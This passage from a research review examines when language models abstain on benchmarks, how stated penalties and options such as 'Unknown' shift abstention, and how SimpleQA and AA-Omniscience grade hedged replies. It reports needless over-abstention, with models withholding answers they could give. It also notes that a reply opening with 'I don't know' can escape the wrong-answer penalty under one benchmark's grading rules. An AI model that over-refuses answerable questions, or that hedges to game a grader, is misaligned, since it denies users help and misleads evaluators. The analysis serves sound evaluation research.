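| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 21.6% | 4.6% |
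| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 38.1% | 7.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 23.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 12.0% | 5.4% |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of the questions, which Ling and colleagues call "abstention inflation". When the models did answer, they were right about 91% of the time, up from 79% (derived). But per 100 questions, the "Unknown" option removed about 20 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so the net score fell, by 2 to 8 points for every model on both sets (derived).

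Ling and colleagues then repeated the questions on which a model had chosen "Unknown", this time with only two options. The models answered about 66% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers infer that the models could answer about 32% of these questions without guessing, since correct guesses on half of the remaining 68% would bring the total to 66%.

The paper calls the 32% a strict lower bound, but that bound holds only if a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that was 66% sure of every answer would give the same result without fully knowing any of them. Abstaining when 66% sure is a mistake under the net score, but it would be sensible for someone who minds a wrong answer more than twice as much as they value a right one.

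Accuracy on the second attempt also varied widely around the average, from 52.5% to 83.4%. The lowest figure, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, was for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD. Ling and colleagues call this the clearest single case against genuine uncertainty because the model chose "Unknown" so often, but its second-attempt accuracy shows that it had good reason to abstain on those puzzles. The cases where models abstained less and then did well on the second attempt are stronger evidence of needless abstention.

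The wording of the option had little effect. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" worked as well as "Unknown", and even random words such as "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it couldn't determine the answer and would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Moving the option to another position changed the rate by at most 4.1 points. The choices were also fairly stable. When the researchers repeated these questions, the models abstained all three times on 66% of them.

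Ling and colleagues conclude that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention. Another explanation is that the third option changes the question. In formal logic, "unknown" is the correct answer when the premises neither prove nor refute a conclusion, and both question sets include such items, though the researchers left them out of the main test. A model that can't find a proof may reasonably lean towards "false" if the only other option is "true". When there is a third option, failing to find a proof looks just like a case where the premises leave the conclusion open, and a model can guess that "Cerulean" means "unknown" when it appears next to "true" and "false".

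Two other results fit this explanation. When the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, at least 94.6% of the replies cited the question rather than the model's own ability. Ling and colleagues take that as a failure of self-knowledge, but a model would give the same reply if it had used "Unknown" as a judgment about the premises. And on 600 of the left-out items, where "Unknown" was the right answer, the models chose it 85% of the time, against 34.5% in the main test, so they overused the option but still chose it more often when it was correct.

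The paper also argues that the models work out the right answer and then override it at the last moment, but the evidence is weak. When the models abstained, a separate classifier found that their written reasoning reached the right conclusion in 40.6% of cases and the opposite one in 37.4%. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that this is indistinguishable from an even split.

Larger models may be less prone to the problem. In Google's open Gemma 4 family, training to follow instructions raised abstention in the two smallest models but made little difference in the two largest, which have 26 and 31 billion parameters.

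The effect almost vanished on questions with four options. Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average, and no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time. The four-option questions were mostly easier, but that can't fully explain the difference. GPT-5.4-nano got 51% right on LogiQA, a four-option logic test, and chose "Unknown" on under 6% of the questions. On FLD, it got 62% right with two options, and chose "Unknown" on 69% of the questions when that was added as a third.

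### "None of the above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance"

The four-option test always included the right answer. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the right option in multiple-choice medical questions with an abstention option, worded as "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". They tested 17 models on three question sets, the most realistic of which comes from complex cases published in the journals of the American Medical Association.

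On those cases, which had three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" slightly more than half the time. It chose "I don't know" 25% of the time, the same rate as random choice among four options, and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Averaged across all 17 models, the three responses ranked in the same order on each question set.

Guo and colleagues treat the three wordings as equivalent because each avoids acting on a wrong diagnosis, but the wordings differ in meaning. A doctor who is sure that the right diagnosis is missing from the list can honestly choose "None of the above", while "I don't know" would be misleading. That difference could explain some of the gap, but it doesn't justify GPT-5.2's choice of a wrong diagnosis in the other 75% of cases, because "I don't know" was still the best option available.

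This sensitivity to wording seems to conflict with the logic puzzles, where even the label "Cerulean" worked. The number of options may explain the difference. A third option next to "true" and "false" has an obvious role whatever it is called. In a list of diagnoses, a model can infer the last option's purpose only from its wording, and it has several plausible answers to choose instead. The two studies also used different models, so this explanation is a guess.

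The researchers also offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together, telling models to pick the first if they could rule out every diagnosis and the second if they weren't certain. On average, the models chose "I don't know" on 5% to 9% of the questions, depending on the question set, and a wrong diagnosis on 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

According to the paper's abstract, merely including "I don't know" as an option increases wrong answers, but the detailed results show no consistent increase or decrease. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, the added option cut its wrong answers by 2 points on MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and raised them by 3 on the journal cases. When it reasoned step by step, wrong answers rose by 7 points on MedQA and fell by 6 on the journal cases. GPT-5.2 answered only 400 questions from each set, so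 the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

### What carries over to factual recall

Factual benchmarks such as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience offer no answer options, and a blind guess at a birth date or a court case is almost never right. Needless abstention should therefore lose fewer right answers there than on true/false puzzles, where blind guesses are right half the time. The results of the guess instructions in the previous section support this. GPT-5-mini was right on about one in eleven of the SimpleQA questions it had first declined and Claude Opus 4.5 on about one in four, compared with two in three for the logic puzzles. The 19.8-point loss is good evidence that the form of a question can suppress right answers, but it would be a poor estimate of the loss caused by AA-Omniscience's instruction.

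The SimpleQA figures are not a direct estimate either, because they describe answers that the models withheld when the prompt didn't mention abstaining. An abstention instruction affects the remaining answers. If a model drops its least certain answers first, the next ones it withholds will be correct more often than those it was already withholding, and that share will keep rising as it abstains more.

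Abstaining also loses more right answers when a model is more accurate. Dropping answers at random would have raised GPT-5-mini's net score on the bare SimpleQA questions, because most of its attempts were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro, however, was right on about 72% of its attempts (derived), so dropping ten answers at random would have removed about seven right ones and three wrong ones. An abstention instruction would therefore improve Gemini's net score only if the model could identify its own mistakes much better than chance.

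## Stating a penalty for wrong answers

A prompt that states a numerical penalty for wrong answers specifies how sure a model should be before it answers, which an abstention instruction doesn't do. Some testers state the penalty in the prompt, but others apply it only when they calculate the scores.

### Hidden and stated penalties

The AA-Omniscience prompt doesn't mention that a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. Under this scoring, a model that answers with a 40% chance of being right loses points on average.

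Because a penalty the model isn't told about can't affect its replies, a tester can collect them once and score them under any penalty. Kalai and colleagues did this with four models' replies to bare SimpleQA questions, according to *Reproducing the experiments*. Claude Opus 4.5 came last with no penalty, but second with a penalty of one point per error, with a mean score of 0.07 against 0.05 for GPT-5 and 0.02 for Grok 4. A penalty of three points would have given Opus 4.5 about −0.53, GPT-5 −0.83 and Grok 4 −0.92 (derived). Gemini 3 Pro scores highest in all three cases.

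Stating a penalty in the prompt can change how models reply as well as how they rank. Kalai and colleagues call a prompt that includes the scoring rules an "open rubric", and they want existing benchmarks to use open rubrics. Most popular benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers at all. Of the ten that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little.

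### The break-even probability

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p* is above the answering threshold, *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

A tester can set the same threshold without a penalty by giving *t* points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. Answering then earns *p* points on average, so it gives a higher average score than abstaining only when *p* is greater than *t*. To convert a score from the credit version to the penalty version, subtract *t* and divide by 1 − *t*. A correct answer stays at 1, an abstention becomes 0 and a wrong answer becomes −*t*/(1 − *t*), which equals −*L*.

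The table follows one question through four penalties, for a model with a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Answering, with the penalty | Answering, with the credit | Abstaining, with the credit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Abstain |

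Both versions always favour the same choice, but the wrong choice lowers the expected score by very different amounts. With a threshold of 0.9, answering at 60% confidence instead of abstaining lowers it by 3 points in the penalty version and 0.3 in the credit version. A strongly negative score therefore partly reflects the scoring scale.

*Answer or Abstain* (2026), a theoretical paper, measures the shortfall from a perfect score instead. An abstention falls 1 point short. With a penalty of *L*, an error falls 1 + *L* points short, which is 4 points at a threshold of 0.75 and 10 at 0.9. High penalties magnify the effect of faults in the answer key. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, and if a perfect model had that share of its answers wrongly marked as errors, its score with a penalty of 9 would be 0.70 instead of 1 (derived).

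### Four models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues also tested the four models on the full SimpleQA set with stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They used the version of the prompt that gives credit for abstaining because they consider it easier to understand. In Moon's reproduction, the 0.75 prompt tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and adds that an abstention scores as 75% correct, so the model doesn't have to work out the threshold itself.

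The models generally abstained more when the stated threshold was higher. This table shows their scores with one point deducted for each error. The last two columns add the consistency check described earlier, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree.

| Model | Penalty hidden | Penalty stated | Hidden, with check | Stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
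| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty raised every score and reversed the order of the bottom three. The smaller gaps could be due to chance, but Grok 4 went from 0.05 behind Opus 4.5 to 0.08 ahead. On this evidence, the order of two models on a leaderboard can depend on whether the prompt states the penalty.

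The gains also show that the models were more likely to withhold wrong answers than right ones. Withholding answers at random moves a positive score towards zero, so it could not have raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. If GPT-5 was about as accurate as before on the questions it still answered, it withheld roughly 13 more wrong answers than right ones per 100 questions (derived). For Grok 4, the difference was about 20.

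For three of the models, checking for consistency on bare questions did at least as well as stating the penalty, and for Grok 4 it did almost as well. GPT-5 reached 0.28 with the check alone and 0.18 with the stated penalty alone. So GPT-5 still made many avoidable errors when told the penalty, and a second answer exposed some of them. The comparison isn't equal, though, because the check needs extra calls to the model.

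With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The negative scores also mean that each model was right on less than 75% of the questions it answered when the prompt set a threshold of 75%, and on less than 90% when the threshold was 90% (derived). The check improved the scores at these penalties too.

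### Eleven models that rarely abstained

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded much less to stated penalties. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, on school-level maths problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). MedQA and GPQA are multiple choice, so the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

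The penalties were 1, 5, 25 and 100 points, and a control run allowed abstention but set no penalty. The prompt listed the points for each outcome and told the model to "provide an answer that maximizes the expected reward". It did not state the confidence thresholds for answering, which would be 50%, 83%, 96% and 99% (derived).

On GSM8K, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of the problems, whatever the penalty. On MedQA, they never abstained in about 70,000 replies (derived). The same answer format did yield abstentions on GPQA, which makes a scoring fault a less likely explanation for the zero. GPT-4o's abstention rate on GPQA rose from 4.9% in the control to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%.

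Some of this reluctance to abstain was reasonable. The models got 85% to 96% of the GSM8K problems right in the control. At those rates, answering every problem earns a positive score with a penalty of 1 or 5, so it beats always abstaining (derived). The larger penalties are a better test because, with 25 points off for each error, even a model that is right 96% of the time scores slightly below zero if it never abstains.

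The error rates that Mohamadi and colleagues report don't support their claim that every model scored below zero on MedQA with a penalty of 5 or more. The best model was wrong on about 6% of the questions. If it answered every question, its score with a penalty of 5 would be about 0.64 (derived).

The highest penalty has a different weakness, which is that it requires near-perfect marking. If just 1% of a test's reference answers were wrong, a model that knew every right answer would score −0.01 with a penalty of 100 (derived). Never abstaining is still a poor policy for a model that gets a third of the questions wrong, as the weakest one did on MedQA.

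### Why the results differ

The two studies used different models, questions and wordings of the rule, so comparing them directly can't identify the cause. Some results within the studies and from other experiments narrow down the possible causes.

Question difficulty affects whether a model abstains. GPT-4o received the same kind of prompt on MedQA and GPQA but abstained only on GPQA, where the models' accuracy was generally low. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that harder questions make uncertainty easier for a model to detect. SimpleQA is also hard, and three of the four models Kalai and colleagues tested got less than half of it right when given only the questions. But difficulty can't fully explain abstention, since the least accurate model on MedQA also never abstained there.

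The answer options may have contributed. Ling and colleagues found that models rarely chose "Unknown" when a question had four other options, and MedQA and GPQA both have four. SimpleQA has none, so a model that doesn't recall the answer can't pick one from a list. GSM8K has no options either, but models answered it with high accuracy and so had little reason to abstain.

The prompts differ most in how much the model has to work out. Kalai and colleagues' prompt states the confidence threshold and tells the model to abstain below it. With Mohamadi and colleagues' prompt, the model has to work out that a 100-point penalty calls for 99% confidence, and it might also interpret "provide an answer" as a request not to abstain. Whether the prompt describes a penalty or a credit seems to matter less. Kalai and colleagues got similar results with both in a small check, although their example of a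 penalty prompt also states the threshold.

GPT-4o is an older model, but its age can't explain why it never abstained on MedQA when the threshold was 99%. Moon cites a 2026 experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the prompt gave it a threshold of only 10%.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty for wrong answers and found that several frontier models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was so extreme that frequent abstention was the best policy. The models also didn't adjust their stated confidence to the penalty. The researchers criticise this, but it seems correct, because the penalty for an error doesn't change the chance of making one.

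Moon comes closest to replicating Kalai and colleagues' experiment, using their wording with four small open models on a sample of SimpleQA Verified. These models also scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, but none abstained detectably more at 0.9. The wording and type of question therefore aren't enough to produce the response Kalai and colleagues saw. The model probably also has to be more capable, though Moon's small sample could have missed a modest effect.

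Hard questions and an explicit threshold seem the most likely reasons for the higher abstention in Kalai and colleagues' study. Running both prompts on the same questions and models would test this directly.

### Overconfidence and failure to apply the rule

Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores at high penalties as strong overconfidence. For example, a model might estimate a 95% chance of being right when the true figure is 60%. But a model could also get the same score if it estimated its chances fairly well but failed to compare them with the threshold.

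In one condition of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), right answers and refusals scored zero and wrong answers lost a point, so a model could never gain by answering, however confident it was. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions, which overconfidence can't explain.

The same models could handle the payoffs when there was no question to answer. Wu and colleagues offered them a bet with four options and the same scoring, and the models refused it 93% to 99% of the time. The researchers infer that models can reason about expected value but often fail to do so when they also have to solve a problem and estimate their confidence.

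An experiment tested this by splitting the task into three prompts. The model answered the question, then estimated its confidence, then decided whether to submit the answer. The experiment compared this with a single prompt that stated the scoring and another single prompt that also listed the three steps. These are the average scores for six models from 2024, with a penalty of 8 points for a wrong answer.

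| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring not stated | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Scoring stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Scoring stated, with three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Three separate prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Stating the scoring rule in the prompt barely helped, and listing the steps didn't help much either. Putting the steps in separate prompts helped a lot, but it also made the models too cautious when the penalty for a wrong answer was small. When a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, the average GPQA score fell from 0.41 with no scoring rule stated to 0.36 with separate prompts.

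GPT-4o's results suggest that a model can still be overconfident when it applies the rule. With separate prompts, it scored −0.05 on GPQA with a penalty of 8, but −1.12 with a penalty of 4. A model that chooses well when to answer shouldn't score lower under a smaller penalty. The confidence thresholds for these penalties are 89% and 80%, so GPT-4o's confidence in many of its answers was probably between those figures, and it submitted them only under the smaller penalty. When it had to answer every question, it was right on only about 52% of them (derived).

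Moon removed the need to estimate confidence by telling a small model the probability that its answer was correct. Moon also showed the model the answer and the threshold, then asked it whether to submit the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.04. It rose to 0.18 when the prompt contained no question, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding about bets.

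Two somewhat larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this test, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they judged their own answers under a prompt that offered "I abstain" as a reply, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rates by only about 3 percentage points.

Models' abstentions can still depend on their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the confidence that models stated predicted their abstentions in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for a second measure of confidence that better separated right answers from wrong ones. A model can therefore abstain on the questions it is least sure of and still set its confidence threshold too high or too low.

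### High abstention without a response to the threshold

A rise in abstention after a tester states a penalty is weak evidence that the model is following the rule. Moon gave 12 versions of four small open models 500 short factual questions, using several prompt wordings. The table shows the average abstention rates. Every prompt that stated a threshold set it at 0.75.

| Prompt | Abstained |
|---|---|
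| No rule | 4% |
| Kalai and colleagues' rule | 20% |
| The rule as point penalties | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| The rule and a request for brevity | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| The rule and a line limiting replies to an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

Simply permitting the model to abstain had a much larger effect than the numerical rule, and naming "I abstain" as a possible reply had the largest effect. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the "I abstain" line and by 5.5 points without it. A model that followed the rule would have abstained at least as often at the higher threshold.

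The models with the "I abstain" line were also far too cautious for a threshold of 0.5. They answered 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. Moon then set the threshold outside the model, by converting each model's self-assessment into a probability and submitting only the answers above 50%. With this policy, the models answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, and every version scored higher. But Moon had fitted the conversion using the correct answers to the same test questions, which gave the policy an advantage. When Moon fitted the conversion on one set of questions and applied it to another, the policy sometimes did worse than the "I abstain" line.

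Penalties during training can have a stronger effect. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward a small Qwen model received for abstaining during training, and the model's rate of "I don't know" answers to medical questions went from 0% to 41%. But it is harder to train a model to respond to a penalty stated in the prompt. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty on maths problems, the abstention rate varied by 34 points across the models. When they trained a single model with different penalties in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 points.

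Moon trained one model on prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words." raised this to at least 93%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the request for brevity still eliminated most of its abstentions.

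### Users rarely state a penalty

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot a question, and that questions without one are closer to real use. A benchmark with hidden penalties suited to each context could also test whether a model recognises how serious an error would be, which a stated penalty can't test. Kalai and colleagues note that assessing different harms is difficult.

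They argue for stating the penalty because it gives every model the same target. Otherwise, the right amount of abstention is a matter of opinion. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator, so no single unstated penalty suits both.

This is a good argument about fairness, but it doesn't show that a stated-penalty score predicts what users will see. A model could follow every stated threshold exactly and still guess whenever a user doesn't state one. Default behaviour can differ greatly from behaviour under a stated rule: GPT-5-mini abstained often on bare questions but almost never when told that wrong answers carried no penalty. Adding a penalty to the prompt tests whether someone can change the default that bare questions measure.

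The second ability is useful in practice because a company can put a threshold in its system prompt even if its customers never mention one. The company would need to test several thresholds to tell whether the model abstains according to the number or just because the prompt invites it to.

Scoring every reply as correct, wrong or an abstention also leaves out hedged answers, which people often give. Someone who is 60% sure can say "I would guess" and then give the answer. Kalai and colleagues describe their three categories as deliberately simple and would like evaluations to handle such replies. Until evaluations do, graders have to count a hedged answer as either an attempt or an abstention. With a penalty of 9, counting a wrong hedged answer as an attempt instead of an abstention lowers the score by nine points.

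## What the grading rules count as an attempt

A benchmark's grading prompt, a page or two of definitions and examples, determines whether a hedged answer counts as an attempt. The same answer can count as an attempt under one prompt but not under another.

In SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues count a reply as not attempted if it doesn't fully give the reference answer but doesn't contradict it either. A reply can therefore count as an abstention without admitting ignorance. In one of the grading prompt's examples, the reference answer is 120k citations, and "more than 50k" counts as not attempted. In another, a reply that admits not knowing the names of Barack Obama's children but says he has three counts as incorrect, because he has two.

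AA-Omniscience relies more on admissions of ignorance to decide what counts as an attempt. Jackson and colleagues grade a reply as "not attempted" only if it refuses, leaves out the answer, states that the model doesn't know it, or asks for more context or tools.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced FACTS Parametric, Google's set of 2,104 factual questions based on what users ask about. Its grading follows SimpleQA's scheme but changes some of the examples and adds an "unknown" label for replies where the grading model can't determine whether they match the reference. The paper doesn't print the grading prompt, so most of its rules can't be compared.

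| | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience | FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Correct, incorrect, not attempted | The same three | The same three, plus partial answer | SimpleQA's three, plus unknown |
| One hedged guess | Same label as a firm answer | Same label as a firm answer | No general rule | Not published |
| Several candidates, none chosen | Incorrect | Not attempted | Not attempted if the reply admits not knowing | Not published |
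| Part of the answer | Incorrect, or not attempted if the reply admits the gap | Same as SimpleQA | Partial if nearly complete | Not published |
| Number more precise than the reference | Correct if it rounds to the reference | Correct if within a stated range | Correct in one example, partial in another | Some references state a range |

### A reply that names two candidates

The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an example question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology. The reference answer is Carl Ginet. The sample reply contains an admission of not knowing, followed by "it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". The prompt labels the reply not attempted because of this admission.

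Under SimpleQA's rules, the fake-barns reply would probably get a different label, incorrect. It contains the full reference answer, so it doesn't meet the definition of not attempted. The rules allow a correct reply to hedge or guess as long as it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, and "Goldman or Ginet" doesn't strictly contradict "Ginet". But in the closest example, a reply that offers three possible pairs of names for Obama's daughters, one of them right, is labeled incorrect. A grading model that followed the definitions instead of the example could reasonably label the fake-barns reply correct.

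Haas and colleagues moved that example to the "not attempted" list for SimpleQA Verified. Under their rules, a reply may mention several candidate answers, but it must eventually commit to one, and the grading model judges only that one.

The next table adds three variations on the reply. "Probably" marks labels that the rules imply without settling.

| Reply (the reference is Carl Ginet) | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience |
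|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know, but it could have been Goldman or Ginet." | Probably incorrect | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| "I don't know, but it could have been Goldman." | Incorrect | Incorrect | Probably not attempted |
| "I'm not sure, but I think it was Goldman." | Incorrect | Incorrect | Probably incorrect |
| "I don't know, but it could have been Ginet." | Correct | Correct | Probably not attempted |

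Both versions of SimpleQA count a single wrong guess as an error even if it is hedged, and their prompts list "although i'm not sure, i think" as a phrase that doesn't excuse an error. The AA-Omniscience prompt has no such rule. The reasoning of its fake-barns example makes a reply that opens with "I don't know" an abstention whatever follows. But if a wrong guess follows, the reply is also an error under the prompt's definition of incorrect, which covers any answer that differs in meaning from the reference. The third reply uses "I'm not sure", which is weaker than "I don't know", so it is more likely to count as an error.

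If grading models follow the example, an AA-Omniscience reply that opens with "I don't know" and then guesses scores zero whether the guess is right or wrong. The opening therefore spares the model the one-point penalty for a wrong answer. Such replies may be rare on AA-Omniscience because it asks models for just the answer. SimpleQA gives models only the question, which leaves more room for a paragraph of hedging.

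SimpleQA counts a wrong answer as incorrect even if the model hedges. Otherwise, a model could hedge every answer, get credit for the right ones and never be marked wrong. However, the rule also treats a tentative wrong answer as no better than a confident one, although a reader is more likely to check the tentative one. *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark that relies mainly on human graders, classes a wrong answer as a "hallucination" only if the model presents it as fact. A wrong answer given with expressed uncertainty is an "error", as is "I don't know". HalluScore's hallucination rate therefore leaves out some replies that SimpleQA would count as incorrect.

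Haas and colleagues count a list of guesses as an abstention, so that a model can't gain by listing them. But SimpleQA's written rules already counted such a list as incorrect, which lowers the F-score more than an abstention does, so on paper the change is more lenient. It does make grading more consistent if grading models had been labelling lists unpredictably.

Moon's results give some idea of how often the choice of rule changes whether a reply counts as an attempt. The study's main grading model judged the content of the whole reply, using Kalai and colleagues' version of the SimpleQA prompt. Moon also ran a simple program that classified replies as abstentions or not from their first sentence. The two methods disagreed about abstention on 6.2% of roughly 3,300 replies (derived). These replies came from small open models and weren't drawn purely at random, so the share could be quite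 different for other models or samples.

### Claims that the answer doesn't exist

To find weak spots in SimpleQA's grading prompt, Haas and colleagues had a grading model label each reply ten times, at a setting that makes its output more random. They read the replies whose labels varied most. Some neither answered the question nor admitted ignorance. For example, one question asks how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in his department. The reference answer is 7, but the reply was that the show never gives an exact number.

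The claim that the information is missing is false if the reference answer, 7, is right, and a user could easily believe it. But it contains no number that contradicts 7. In SimpleQA's grading prompt, a statement that Obama has no children is an example of an incorrect answer, and a reply that the model needs to search the web is an example of "not attempted". SimpleQA Verified adds more examples of evasive replies, all graded "not attempted", including one that a provided text doesn't contain the information. Under the expanded prompt, a false claim that the information is missing therefore probably counts as an abstention.

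### Extra details and approximate numbers

A reply can also give the right answer and then add something false. SimpleQA's grading prompt allows hedged answers only if they contain "no incorrect information or contradictions", but the grading model is given only a short reference answer, so it would have to rely on its training to check any other details. In SimpleQA Verified, extra information doesn't affect the grade unless it contradicts the reference answer.

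Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, chose a stricter standard, under which one false detail makes the whole answer a hallucination even if the main answer is right. They had people label 900 answers this way, then gave the same answers to seven grading models. They used one prompt to have the models flag anything that the reference didn't support, and another to have them flag only contradictions and false claims. For most combinations of grading model and answering model, the second prompt brought the labels closer to the human ones and reduced the bias towards flagging good answers. Some improvement was to be expected, since the human labellers used the same standard as the second prompt. But both prompts were tested on the same answers, so the change in labels came from the wording alone.

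For numbers, SimpleQA requires a match "to the last significant figure" of the reference answer. That works for a reference of 120k, since any answer that rounds to 120k is correct, but it is harsh on long numbers. For example, the reference for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578, and a reply of 2,111,532 was incorrect under SimpleQA's rules. SimpleQA Verified instead adds an acceptable range to the reference, in this case about 5% either way.

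Adding these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. Because the model answers nearly every question, this amounts to about 20 more correct answers (derived). The ranges would not have changed the attempt rate. Haas and colleagues give no similar figure for their new rules on hedging, which could change it.

### Conflicts inside the AA-Omniscience prompt

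AA-Omniscience kept the significant-figure rule and added a label for partial answers, but its examples apply them inconsistently. In one example, the reference for a company's earnings is "100 million", and "100.2 million" is graded correct because it matches to the last significant figure. In another, the reference for a company's profit in millions of dollars is "28", and "28.1 million" is graded a partial answer because it "provides more detail than is required". Both replies are slightly more precise than the reference and round to it, and the prompt doesn't explain why only the first gets full credit.

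The prompt also contains an example about a version of NumPy, a software library. The reference answer is "1.5.0", and a reply of "1.5" is marked incorrect with the explanation that it is "correct but incomplete". The label is defensible, because another rule requires version numbers to match exactly and the question asks for all three parts. But the explanation is close to the prompt's own definition of a partial answer, which is accurate and nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail, so it could lead a grading model to mark other incomplete answers as incorrect.

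Both prompts include an example from SimpleQA in which a height of "1.75" is graded correct when the reference is 1.73 metres. The example is meant to show that a reply can leave out the unit, but 1.75 breaks the significant-figure rule. SimpleQA Verified fixed this by changing the reply to 1.74 and adding a range that includes it.

When a rule and an example in the prompt conflict, the label depends on the grading model. The same model may label similar replies differently, and another may tend towards a different label. Changing a label from correct to partial, or from partial to incorrect, takes one point off the total used to calculate the net score but doesn't affect the attempt rate. Changing it from incorrect to not attempted, as with the hedged guesses, affects both the net score and the attempt rate.

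### The same 100 replies under different labels

In this invented example, a model gives 100 replies, of which 50 are right, 20 are plainly wrong and 15 are plain refusals. Another 10 are near misses that would count as partial under AA-Omniscience's rules, and 5 contain "I don't know" followed by two candidate answers, one of them right. The table shows how the same replies are graded under five sets of rules.

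| Treatment of the unclear replies | Attempt rate | Error rate | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses and two-candidate replies incorrect | 85% | 35% | 70% | 15 |
| Near misses incorrect, two-candidate replies not attempted | 80% | 30% | 60% | 20 |
| Near misses partial, two-candidate replies not attempted | 80% | 20% | 40% | 30 |
| Near misses unknown and not counted as attempts, two-candidate replies not attempted | 70% | 20% | 40% | 30 |
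| Near misses unknown and left out of all totals, two-candidate replies not attempted | 78% | 22% | 50% | 33 |

The partial label lowers the hallucination rate by 20 points because near misses leave the numerator but stay in the denominator. With an "unknown" label, the tester also has to decide whether an undecided reply counts as an attempt, and readers can't interpret the attempt rate without knowing that choice.

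Unclear replies are probably less common in practice than in this example. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, probably gave partial answers to about 4% of AA-Omniscience's questions. Counting those as incorrect would have raised its hallucination rate from 26% to about 31% (both derived).

The "unknown" label seems to matter even less. Cheng and colleagues report each model's accuracy, its accuracy on attempted questions and its share of replies not attempted. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share attempted. For nearly every model, the shares attempted and not attempted add up to slightly less than 100%, which is consistent with leaving unknown replies out of the attempts. If so, unknown replies are under 1% of the total for all 15 models (derived). The paper also averages three grades per reply, so a reply can count as partly attempted.

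### Rewritten versions of SimpleQA's rules

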